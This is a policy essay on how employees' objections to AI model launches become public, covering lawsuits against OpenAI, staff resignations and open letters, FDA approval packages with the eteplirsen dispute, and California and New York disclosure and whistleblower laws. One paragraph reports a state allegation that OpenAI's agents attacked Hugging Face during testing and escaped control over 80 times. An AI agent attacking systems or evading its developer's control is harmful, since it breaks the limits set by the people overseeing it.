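In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. Their son had died by suicide that April, at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *Raine v. OpenAI* is mainly about what GPT-4o told him, but his parents also argued that OpenAI had knowingly put speed ahead of safety when it launched the model. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported their allegation that Altman moved up the launch date to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*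 reports that they also alleged Altman had personally overruled safety staff who demanded more time for red teaming.

These allegations go well beyond the Post's report, which said that leaders set the date and employees complained, but not that Altman personally overruled anyone. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI "did a week of testing instead of months of testing". But the single week covered the catastrophic-risk evaluations, and outside red teaming had begun in March.

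The weakest claim concerns Ilya Sutskever. In a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal nonprofit, the family's side said they expected to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team had objected to the release of GPT-4o and that Sutskever had quit over it. OpenAI announced his resignation the day after the launch. But the Post reported that he had been absent from the company since Altman's return the previous November, so he had an obvious earlier reason to leave. The lawyers may have evidence that the Post lacked, but in the press release they only promised it.

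The staff's objection is also hard to connect to Adam Raine's death. The tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week were for dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, so a second week of them probably wouldn't have shown how the model responds to a suicidal teenager over months of conversation, though more general red teaming might have. A jury could still treat the rush as evidence of the company's attitude, but it would need other evidence to conclude that heeding the objection would have saved Raine.

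Other plaintiffs have since repeated the story. In June 2026, two complaints from the Tech Justice Law Project, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), quoted the remark about the launch party and alleged that Altman had overruled his safety team. Florida made almost the same allegations that month. The quotation comes from one anonymous person who spoke to one newspaper in 2024, but someone who read about the party in three court documents might think that three plaintiffs had each found evidence of dissent.

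### What discovery can bring out

Plaintiffs have to write a complaint before they can see the company's files, so it is normal for them to rely on newspapers at first. Better evidence may come through discovery. Suppose that the engineer's email about the leaking biology filter is sitting on a company server. It would have to travel a long way to reach the public:

1. Someone suffers harm and sues. A customer who merely wonders whether the filter works usually can't, because private plaintiffs generally need an injury.
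2. The company asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge may postpone discovery until deciding, and if the company wins, the email stays where it is.
3. The victims' lawyers request documents, such as every message about the filter in the month before launch. The company's lawyers argue about the scope, search for the messages and withhold any that are privileged.
4. The lawyers question witnesses under oath, in depositions. They might ask the head of safety what happened to the engineer's request for another week.
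5. The judge usually issues a protective order, which lets the company mark documents as confidential. The victims' lawyers can then read the email but can't publish it.
6. A lawyer attaches the email to a court filing or shows it to a jury, and the judge declines to seal it. Only now can outsiders read it. If the two sides settle first, they probably never will.

Discovery is therefore a poor way to warn anyone, because it starts after harm, which may come long after the launch. In the Raine case, the suit was filed 15 months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and neither side had yet questioned a witness.

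Litigation also produces a skewed sample of dissent. If the company had fixed the filter when the engineer complained, the attack might not have happened, and there would be no lawsuit to reveal the email. When there is a lawsuit, the victims' lawyers present the most damaging emails and the company's lawyers present the most reassuring ones. Neither side has any reason to explain an ordinary disagreement that ended in a reasonable compromise.

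The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's safety review came out about two years after the model's launch, because Elon Musk, unusually, had the money to take his lawsuit against OpenAI to trial. The lawsuit wasn't about the model. Once the evidence was public, others with grievances could use it too. The Lines complaint cites Sutskever's accusation that Altman habitually lied, although the accusation had nothing to do with the harm alleged in that complaint.

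### What the states have made public

State attorneys general can avoid some of these obstacles because they don't need to have suffered an injury themselves and can demand documents before suing. In August 2026, for example, the Office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce records under the state's consumer protection law. But the states' lawsuits have so far revealed very little new about objections to launches.

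Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, told a news conference that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings, Fortune (2026) reported. But in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state makes all its claims, except those about OpenAI's public statements, "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but lacks first-hand knowledge. The footnotes on the warnings cite mostly news articles and testimony from Musk's lawsuit. The complaint relies especially on an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than 100 people.

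According to that article, Florida describes a 2023 release, apparently GPT-4 Turbo, for which Altman said legal counsel had advised that no safety review was necessary. When somebody asked OpenAI's general counsel about it, he replied, "ugh … confused where sam got that impression." This fits Murati's testimony that Altman's claim was untrue. But Florida says Altman made the claim to OpenAI's president, while Murati testified that he made it to her. He may have told both, or the state's lawyers may have mixed up the two.

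Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reported that Iowa accused the company of failing to warn users properly or restrict minors' use, and cited lawsuits that families had already brought. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A state's lawsuit adds no new witness if it relies on a family's complaint that is itself based on newspaper reporting.

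California has got more out of OpenAI, though not about a launch. It sued in November over the cyberattack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. If so, an official demand produced an important number. But the state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company. This is one side's account, but it suggests that even the attorney general of OpenAI's home state would have difficulty obtaining an objector's internal emails.

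### Resignations and open letters

People who resign can speak to the public the same day, without going through a judge or a reporter. Their statements have reached far more people than any court filing about a launch, but they have mostly expressed general alarm.

Jan Leike left OpenAI within days of GPT-4o's release and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He didn't name GPT-4o, though readers could easily suspect he had it in mind. Altman's public answer, which the Carrier complaint quotes, was just as broad: "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it". An outsider couldn't tell from this exchange whether Leike had asked for a delay to any model, or what OpenAI would do differently.

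Confidentiality may not fully explain why Leike's criticism was so general. Florida also quotes an email he sent to OpenAI's board, where he had much less reason to hold back details. He wrote that the company was putting "product and revenue above all else", followed by AI capabilities, with "alignment and safety coming third". At least in the lines quoted, his private complaint was also about the company's priorities. Some people criticize in general terms because they are worried about a series of decisions, and no single launch would capture the problem.

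William Saunders, an OpenAI research engineer who had resigned that February, came a little closer to a specific objection. He said in a podcast interview that safety work had repeatedly been "rushed and not very solid" because staff were trying to get a product out on time. Outsiders can learn from this what kind of thing went wrong, and the Post's story about GPT-4o makes it more believable. But in the quoted remark, he doesn't name the product or the rushed work.

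The June 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn" didn't disclose anything about a launch either. It was partly a request for permission to make such disclosures.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, reached the largest audience. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote of the two companies, "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Hopkins counted 104 million views of the post. Its opening lines don't mention a specific model, decision or failed test. Coxon may have had no particular launch to describe, since pretraining researchers work far from the final launch review.

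More than 1,100 people from AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This format practically rules out dissent about a specific launch. A thousand people at competing companies can agree that the whole industry is moving too fast, but most of them know nothing about the biology filter on one company's next model and shouldn't sign a statement about it.

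A post with 104 million views will be almost no help to a legislator who wants to know whether a company overruled its own staff last month, but one tester who talks to a reporter might reveal a great deal.

### Has dissent become easier to see since 2024?

General alarm about AI has clearly become more public. More than a thousand employees now openly sign letters, and former OpenAI staff can criticise the company without risking their equity. Dissent over specific launches shows no such trend. Of the five cases in which employees objected and the product still went into use, four concern releases up to May 2024 and one concerns the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

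Later launches have had less time to produce revelations, so the smaller number of known disputes about them doesn't show that dissent has become rarer or better hidden. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute took 24 months to come out. An identical dispute over a mid-2025 launch probably wouldn't reach outsiders until mid-2027. The short delays among recent cases don't prove that disclosure is getting faster either, because a dispute from this year can only appear in the table if it came out quickly.

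Comparisons between companies are just as unsafe. OpenAI accounts for five of the six cases, which could mean that its staff object more, that its managers listen less, or that more people are looking. It has a large group of outspoken former employees, and Musk's lawsuit put its executives under oath. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counts about 80 injury and state lawsuits against the company. The table contains no objection by an Anthropic, Meta or xAI employee to one of their own company's launches, but that doesn't show that staff there were content.

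The same 80 lawsuits make it likely that more will emerge about OpenAI's older launches. Suppose that each has only a 5% chance of putting an internal objection on the public record. If the cases were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.98.

The true figure is lower, because many of the suits concern the same model and would depend on the same documents, and a single ruling or settlement could end many of them at once. Outsiders may well know much more in 2028 about who objected to GPT-4o in 2024, but by then hardly anyone will be deciding whether to use it.

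## How does drug approval put reviewers' disagreements on the public record?

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new kind of drug, it has 30 days to publish its reviewers' work, including their disagreements about the drug. By contrast, outsiders usually learn of an objection to an AI launch through a leak or a lawsuit, sometimes years later.

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first send the FDA the results of its trials. Doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists at the agency each assess part of the application and write a review. Their managers add memos, and one senior official signs the decision. If the FDA approves the drug, it publishes these documents as an approval package.

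### What the law requires

Congress created this duty in 2007. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 355* requires FDA to publish the package for any drug whose active ingredient it has never approved before, and for comparable biological products such as new antibodies. For other drugs, FDA has to publish the package only after the third request for it under the Freedom of Information Act.

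One part of the package, the summary review, is due within 48 hours of approval unless FDA has to redact it. It sets out the conclusions of every discipline that took part, and it must include:

- any disagreements, whether with the company or within the review team, and how FDA resolved them;
- an explanation of any nonconcurrence, meaning a reviewer's recorded refusal to agree with a conclusion or decision.

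The directors of the responsible division and office must then say whether they agree with the summary. A director who disagrees must write a separate review or an addendum. The package identifies only employees who took part in the decision and consent to being named. FDA can still withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

The most unusual rule is that neither a manager nor the reviewer may alter a scientific review once it is final. A manager who disagrees with the reviewer must say so in a separate document, and FDA publishes both. If Google had had such a rule in 2023, Jen Gennai could have argued that the two reviewers of Bard should not have been advising on its launch, but could not have removed their advice from the finished document.

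The rule does not stop a manager from pressing a reviewer to change a draft. FDA had the rule before it became law. Its *Manual of Policies and Procedures* (2002) barred changes to a final review and directed managers to document their disagreements separately. An AI company could adopt the same rule without waiting for a legislature.

### The dispute over eteplirsen

The best-known disagreement in an approval package concerns eteplirsen, Sarepta Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this genetic disease have almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contracting. They gradually lose the use of their muscles and die young, usually from heart or breathing failure. The FDA had never approved a drug for the disease. Eteplirsen was supposed to help the roughly 13% of patients with certain mutations by getting their cells to make a shortened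 form of dystrophin.

In Sarepta's main trial, four patients took a lower dose, four a higher dose and four a placebo for 24 weeks, after which all 12 took the drug. The trial showed no effect on its main measure, the distance a boy could walk in six minutes. A 2013 paper nevertheless reported a large rise in dystrophin, and many families came to believe the drug worked. The FDA later asked three pathologists to read the stored images again without knowing which patient each came from, and the new results were much less favourable.

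Sarepta's remaining hope was accelerated approval. FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease if it changes a laboratory measure in a way that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, as long as the company runs further trials to confirm the benefit. Everyone at FDA agreed that dystrophin was sensible to measure, but they disagreed about how much of it would be enough to meet that standard.

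After 180 weeks of treatment, the boys had on average 0.93% of the normal amount of dystrophin. Ellis Unger, who directed the office that would normally have signed the decision, doubted that the drug had produced all of it. He pointed out in *Agency Scientific Dispute* (Unger, 2016) that most of the "before" samples came from other patients, and that the "after" samples came from a different muscle. If the boys had started with 0.30%, about a third of the dystrophin would have been there before they took the drug (0.30 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 0.32).

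A second study gave cleaner evidence of a smaller effect. It compared samples from the same muscle before and after 48 weeks of treatment. In the 12 patients with usable results, dystrophin rose by 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal level. Unger accepted that this increase was real, but thought it far too small to make a benefit reasonably likely. The review team unanimously agreed that FDA shouldn't approve the drug on this evidence.

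Janet Woodcock, who ran FDA's drug centre, disagreed. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, a memo by FDA's acting chief scientist (Borio, 2016), gives the fullest account of her reasons. Woodcock admitted that the main trial had serious flaws, but didn't want to hold them "against the patients". She argued that nobody knew the minimum useful amount of dystrophin, that the studies linking it to patients' health were unreliable, and that even small increases could matter. She also told FDA's outside advisers that regulators worry a great deal about approving a drug that doesn't work and too little about rejecting one that does. These arguments are respectable for a fatal disease with no other approved treatment. Another of her reasons is harder to defend. She told colleagues that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", since without approval it would lack the money to study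 this drug and others like it.

The advisers voted 7–6 against accelerated approval on April 25, 2016. On May 4, Woodcock told the review team that she intended to approve the drug anyway, before she had seen drafts of their final reviews. She signed her decision on July 14. Unger finished his memo two days later and appealed on July 18. He had told her in an email that, to his knowledge, this could be the first time a centre director had overruled both a review team and an advisory committee on whether a drug worked.

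The appeal went to a standing board, chaired by Borio, that judged the process rather than the science. On August 8 the board concluded that Unger had been given an adequate chance to make his case and that Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence. It advised against sending the decision back to her, partly because she had clearly made up her mind.

But the board was troubled by how Woodcock had reached the decision. It feared that her early and heavy involvement "could have chilled scientific debate". One member of the review team, who spoke to the board anonymously, knew the research on dystrophin well enough to comment on her reading of it, but kept quiet because Woodcock had already decided. Apart from Unger and John Jenkins, the head of the new drugs office, only one reviewer sent comments on her draft. At least two members of the team were leaving FDA or had left. The board therefore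 urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or appoint a panel of experts to do it.

Borio added her personal opinion that the evidence didn't support approval. She noted that the drug seemed safe at the doses tested, but that the vein catheters boys would need to receive it carried risks. The review team had wanted Sarepta to test doses of at least 200 mg per kilogram a week, but the trials had gone no higher than 50.

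On September 16, Califf sided with Woodcock. According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, he wrote that he had no more technical expertise than the people already involved, and that the record adequately supported her conclusion. Pink Sheet also reported that Unger and Borio had both criticised his draft, and that Borio thought it played down how little dystrophin the drug produced. The FDA approved eteplirsen on September 19, on condition that Sarepta run another trial, according to Xconomy's *After New Data, FDA Bucks Advisory Panel, Approves Sarepta’s Duchenne Drug*.

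### What outsiders could read

The published file on eteplirsen meets all four tests of legibility. An outsider can learn which decision Unger opposed, what he wanted FDA to do instead, why he distrusted particular muscle samples, and how Woodcock, the board and Califf each answered him. The file even includes objections to the process that managers would rather have kept private. For example, the team attended meetings with patients' families at Woodcock's direction, and the anonymous reviewer described the meetings as "intimidating".

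The disclosure was also fast. Califf's summary of the dispute was public by September 20, the day after the approval, when Lincoln Daily News carried a story based on it. Some of the sharpest criticism took longer to appear. In early November, Clinical Research News' *FDA Officials* (2016) reported on newly posted memos in which Unger and Borio had warned Califf in September against the approval. Anyone who followed the advisory committee's public meeting in April could have heard the reviewers' doubts before FDA decided, but the law didn't require that meeting to reveal a disagreement with Woodcock.

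The prospect of publication seems to have affected what Unger wrote. Two days before the ruling, he told Califf in a note that it was important for "the regulatory record to reflect that there was no scientific basis" for Woodcock's conclusion, according to BioSpace's *This Is Why Woodcock OKed Sarepta’s DMD Drug*. He probably knew by then that he had lost, but he could still write for the record, whereas a dissenter in the same position at an AI company has no such record to write for.

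The approval went ahead regardless, so publishing the dissent didn't give the dissenters any more power, but it did give outsiders something they could cite. Anthem, a large US health insurer, announced in October 2016 that it wouldn't cover eteplirsen because nobody had shown that it helped patients. Anthem might have reached the same view from the trial data alone, but an insurer that refuses to pay for an approved drug has a stronger case when the regulator's own scientists share its doubts.

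Publication also let critics dismiss the reviewers' case as office politics. Califf called for the 2013 paper, whose results even Woodcock considered unreliable, to be retracted. The journal's editor replied that Califf's report came from "internal political squabbling within the FDA", according to BioSpace's *Saga Continues for Sarepta as FDA Head Calls for Retraction*, but offered to review any evidence of an error that Califf sent.

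### Later cases

FDA's leaders have overruled their reviewers several times since. In 2021, the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, over the objections of its statisticians and ignored an advisory committee's recommendation. A congressional inquiry later called the review process "atypical", according to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026).

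In June 2024 Peter Marks, who ran FDA's centre for biological products, overruled three review teams to widen the approval of Elevidys, a Duchenne gene therapy also made by Sarepta. FDA published his memo with the decision. In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment, and FDA then restricted the therapy to patients who can walk. The reviewers had mainly doubted that Elevidys worked, so the deaths did not prove them right.

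The official who overrules FDA's reviewers is sometimes more cautious than they are. In 2025, Marks's successor, Vinay Prasad, limited two COVID-19 vaccines to narrower groups than the reviewers had recommended. Outsiders learned this from memos that FDA itself posted.

These cases don't show that leaders who overrule reviewers usually decide badly. Forrest and colleagues looked for studies of what influences FDA approvals besides trial evidence and found only 15, ten of which used approval speed as a main outcome. The most consistent finding was that the FDA usually agrees with its advisory committees. The disputes that make the news are therefore poor evidence about ordinary decisions. Studying those requires reading a large number of approval packages.

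### How often reviewers disagree

MacGregor and colleagues did this for the 174 packages that FDA published for new drugs and biological products approved from 2011 to 2015. As well as reading the main reviews, they searched the rest of each package for keywords. The 42 packages with at least one disagreement made up 24.1% of the total, and some contained several kinds:

| Subject of disagreement | Packages | Share of all 174 |
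|---|---|---|
| Whether to approve the drug | 12 | 6.9% |
| Which patients should take it | 10 | 5.7% |
| Conditions of approval, such as warnings, further studies or the wording of the label | 35 | 20.1% |

Reviewers disagreed far more often about the terms of an approval than about whether to approve. Objectors may have won concessions even when the dispute was about approval itself. FDA attached a further study or a risk management plan to 11 of the 12 drugs whose approval was disputed, though it might have done so without the objections.

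MacGregor and colleagues counted 155 disagreements, only 18 of which were between reviewers in the same discipline. FDA also published an employee's unsolicited review of the heart drug Entresto, which reviewers from the usual disciplines disputed.

Because FDA publishes these packages only for drugs it approves, the counts are weak evidence that managers favour approval more than their staff do. In disputes over whether to approve, medical reviewers and statisticians opposed approval in 8 of the 10 instances that involved them, while division and office directors opposed it in only 1 of 14. But when a director sides with a sceptical reviewer and FDA rejects the drug, the case never enters the sample. The directors in the sample would therefore appear to favour approval even if they rejected half of the drugs they reviewed.

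### What happened to the disputed drugs

Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023), in *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*, found that among the same 174 products, those with a disagreement in the package faced safety actions less often after approval. They counted a new or stronger warning on the label, a public safety notice from FDA, or a withdrawal for safety reasons as a safety action. FDA took at least one such action for 38.1% of the products that reviewers had disagreed about, compared with 62.1% of the others. The ratio of these rates, or relative risk, is 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.92).

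The disputed products were also more likely to carry a boxed warning, FDA's strongest, at approval (47.7% compared with 31.1%). Eadie and colleagues suggest that disagreement may lead FDA to act early and so reduce the need to act later. For example, if a reviewer who worries about liver damage gets a warning onto the first label, FDA won't have to add it later.

This is plausible, but the study can't prove it, because the two groups of drugs may have differed in other ways. Suppose that FDA eventually takes safety action on 70% of widely used drugs and 30% of rarely used ones, since side effects come to light sooner when more people take a drug. Suppose too that disagreement makes no difference at all. If 80% of the disputed drugs were rarely used, compared with 20% of the others, the rates would be:

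disputed: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%

undisputed: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62%

These invented shares are extreme, but they reproduce the real result almost exactly. The measure may also favour the disputed drugs. A drug that starts with the strongest possible warning has less room to have its warning strengthened later, so it can record fewer safety actions without being any safer.

Even if disagreement makes drugs safer, the study doesn't show that publishing it helps. FDA published the packages for all 174 products, so there was no comparison group whose reviewers disagreed in private. The benefit could come entirely from having several specialists examine the same drug and letting them object, which an AI company could do without publishing anything.

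### What the packages leave out

Even this system misses some dissent, because the law protects what reviewers write but can't make them write down objections they see no point in raising. MacGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they could count only recorded disagreements, so the true rate may be higher than 24%. In the eteplirsen case, most of the review team sent no comments on Woodcock's draft, and their silence would have looked like consent if Unger hadn't appealed.

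FDA's newer review format may hide more disagreement. In 2019 the agency began to replace the separate reviews from each discipline with a single integrated review, organised around the main questions about the drug. This makes the package shorter, less repetitive and easier to read. But MacGregor and colleagues questioned whether FDA would still publish disagreements as the law requires. One of those colleagues, Matthew Herder, raised legal concerns in a 2020 article with Christopher Morten and Peter Doshi. A joint document can reduce a statistician's sharp objection, which a separate review would have shown in full, to a sentence about how the team considered the issue. The 24% figure comes from before the change, and repeating the count on later packages could show whether recorded disagreement has fallen.

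The largest gap concerns drugs that FDA turns down, for which the law requires no package. Outsiders have a right only to the company's safety and effectiveness data, on request, and only in certain circumstances, such as when the company has given up on approval or exhausted its appeals. If a reviewer thought that FDA was wrongly refusing a useful drug, patients who might have benefited will probably never read the argument. AI companies' system cards have the same bias towards products that reach the market. OpenAI staff may have argued fiercely for or against the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but companies don't normally publish a card for a model they haven't launched.

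The FDA began to fill part of this gap in 2025 by publishing complete response letters, which tell companies why it won't approve their applications in their present form. In July it released more than 200 letters for products it later approved, and in September it promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. Companies objected, and Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs broke the FDA's own regulations, according to *Expert*, a report from the regulatory affairs society RAPS. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that the agency was under pressure to pause publication.

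FDA then seems to have stopped publishing the letters, though accounts of the timing differ. *An Incomplete Response*, a guest column in Life Science Leader dated October 28, 2026, places the pause in prompt releases in April, after the law firm Covington & Burling intervened. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026), published on November 12, reports only an apparent pause. FDA published the letters voluntarily and could stop when it chose, but it would need a change in the law to stop publishing approval packages. An AI company could withdraw a voluntary promise to publish dissent as easily as FDA could stop publishing the letters.

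The letters are a poor substitute for packages because they give only the agency's official reasons, much as a system card gives only the developer's. A reader can learn why FDA refused a drug but not whether one of its doctors wanted to approve it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The drug figures give a rough idea of how much AI dissent might be hidden. Outsiders know of internal dissent over four of the 120 launches that, on the earlier guess, five large developers made between 2023 and 2026. If AI staff disagreed as often as FDA's reviewers, there would have been disagreements over about 29 launches (0.241 × 120), or about 8 (0.069 × 120) counting only disagreements about whether to launch at all. Both are well above four. But FDA pays people to review every application and write down their conclusions, so it may record disagreements that an AI company would settle informally.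 The drug figures also include disputes about label wording, and many of the disagreements, including the one over eteplirsen, are mainly about whether a drug works rather than whether it is safe.

A 30-day deadline would also be less useful in AI. A successful drug may stay on the market for decades, and 30 days is less than 1% of even ten years. The same delay is about 16% of the life of a model that its developer replaces after six months. The 48-hour rule for the summary review would suit AI much better, except where publication would help attackers.

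The biggest difference is that Unger worked for the regulator, not Sarepta. He had no Sarepta shares to lose, and his objection couldn't reveal his employer's trade secrets because the drug wasn't his employer's product. If a Sarepta scientist had privately thought that eteplirsen didn't work, the law would not have required FDA to find out or the company to publish that opinion. The engineer with the leaking biology filter is in that scientist's position. The closest AI equivalent to Unger would be a government official, or perhaps an outside evaluator such as METR, who reviewed the model before launch.

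The public learns about doubts inside a drug company differently, as the case of the painkiller Vioxx shows. Merck launched Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck's scientists had already exchanged emails in 1997 about the possibility that patients on Vioxx would have more heart problems in a planned trial than patients on older painkillers. In March 2000, when a large trial found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, wrote to colleagues that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there". In public, Merck argued that naproxen had probably protected the heart.

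The FDA posted an analysis of the heart data from that trial by one of its medical officers in February 2001, before a public meeting of its advisers. Scolnick's email didn't become public until November 2004, when the Wall Street Journal published extracts from Merck's internal emails. Merck was already facing lawsuits by then, and from 2005 lawyers for injured patients showed juries many more of its emails. Merck said that its critics had taken the emails out of context. The emails show that the company's worries about the drug took much longer to come out than the regulator's, but they aren't clear examples of launch dissent, because the 1997 exchange concerned the design of a trial and Scolnick was writing after the launch.

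FDA's reviewers didn't always have the safety data that Merck had. In 2008 Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal used documents from the Vioxx litigation to examine two trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. They found that by April 2001 an internal Merck analysis had counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx, compared with 12 among 1,078 on a placebo. They concluded that Merck hadn't given FDA this analysis promptly. Reviewers can't object to a result they haven't seen, so even a regulator that published every internal disagreement would have had none to publish about this one.

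## What do current laws make companies reveal, and whom do they protect?

No AI law in force in December 2026 requires a company to record or publish its own reviewers' disagreements about a launch. Existing laws contain two kinds of rule. Some require companies to publish information, which can inform the public even if no employee complains. Others forbid companies to punish people who speak up, but don't guarantee that the public will hear what they said.

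A company can obey both laws without revealing internal dissent to outsiders. The engineer who knew the biology filter was leaking could report it to California's attorney general and keep their job, but the public would see only the company's conclusion in the system card.

### What California makes a company publish

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. By the time it launches a new model, it must also publish summaries of:

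- its assessments of catastrophic risk;
- the results;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- anything else it did to meet its framework.

A system card that contains all this satisfies the law, so the law mostly requires what OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing. It is still useful, because a large developer that launched a frontier model before publishing its card, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, would now risk a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company writes the summaries, and it doesn't have to mention if the people who did the assessments reached different conclusions.

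The company may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could later recover an objection that the company redacted, but not one that nobody wrote into the document.

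SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A company that overruled two of its reviewers would take a legal risk by writing "all our reviewers agreed", but much less risk by writing "we determined that the safeguards are sufficient". A cautious lawyer would therefore probably recommend the second statement, which doesn't mention the reviewers.

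Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed risk assessments of internally used models from public view. Companies now send summaries of those assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

### Whom California protects

SB 53's main whistleblower rules cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who works on these risks almost certainly qualifies, but a designer who overhears an argument about them probably doesn't. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, which matters because companies rely on outside testers.

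A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The model must foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of three ways:

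1. giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The engineer's worry about biology could fit. A worry that a chatbot encourages suicidal users probably couldn't fit, even if the chatbot harmed thousands of them, because each death would be a separate incident.

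The law protects the engineer for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem, but not for telling a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. The state also exempts employees' reports from public records requests, though officials may share them with the legislature or other agencies. This secrecy makes reporting safer for the employee, but it also means an objection can reach the government without the public learning about it.

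Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for safety staff, who need only a good-faith belief in the danger or violation to use it. The company must update the person who made the report each month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any director accused in them. This gives safety staff a route to the directors that OpenAI's own framework lacks and creates a written record.

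But the channel is slow. If a company shared reports once a quarter, an objection filed at a random time would take about 45 days on average to reach the directors, and the engineer has four days. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the law soon after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, but credited it with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights.

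### A rushed launch with no catastrophe in sight

An evaluator might get five days for tests that she thinks need three weeks. Even if the model passes and she doesn't expect it to cause a disaster, she may think the tests were too shallow to support the company's confidence. OpenAI staff had a similar complaint about GPT-4o in 2024.

She can't claim to have seen a catastrophic danger, so her protection under SB 53 depends on whether the company broke the transparency rules, which require it to follow its own framework. If the company promised three weeks of testing in its framework, five days of testing is a violation and she can safely report it. If it promised only "appropriate" testing, it can reply that five days was appropriate, and she may struggle to show reasonable cause to believe it broke the rules. She would have another argument if the company misled readers of the system card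 about how thoroughly staff had tested for catastrophic risks.

A vague framework therefore protects the company, because it is harder to violate and gives staff less to report. The same rule could also help dissenters. If a developer promised in its framework to record every reviewer's objection, it would be legally required to do so.

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, an older law that SB 53 leaves in place, protects all employees, not only safety staff, when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law to a government agency, a manager or someone with power to investigate. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that this applies even if the person they tell already knows about the violation. The evaluator might use it if the company had advertised its tests as more thorough than they were, because false advertising is illegal. But if the company broke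 no promise and made no misleading claim, probably neither law would protect her for saying that, in her professional judgement, five days was too short.

Ryan Beiermeister's objections to ChatGPT's "adult mode" show how the gap could affect a real dispute. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite her dismissal in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* and argue that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. SB 53 would make retaliation easier for a covered employee to prove, because it applies California's usual retaliation test, which is fairly generous to employees. The law was already in force when OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in January 2026, but it probably didn't cover her main concerns, because erotica reaching teenagers isn't a catastrophic risk under the statute. Her warning about child-exploitation material might have fitted the older law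 better, if she believed the company was breaking the law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law on what companies must publish at launch and what they may redact. But it requires companies to report incidents to a new state office within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million.

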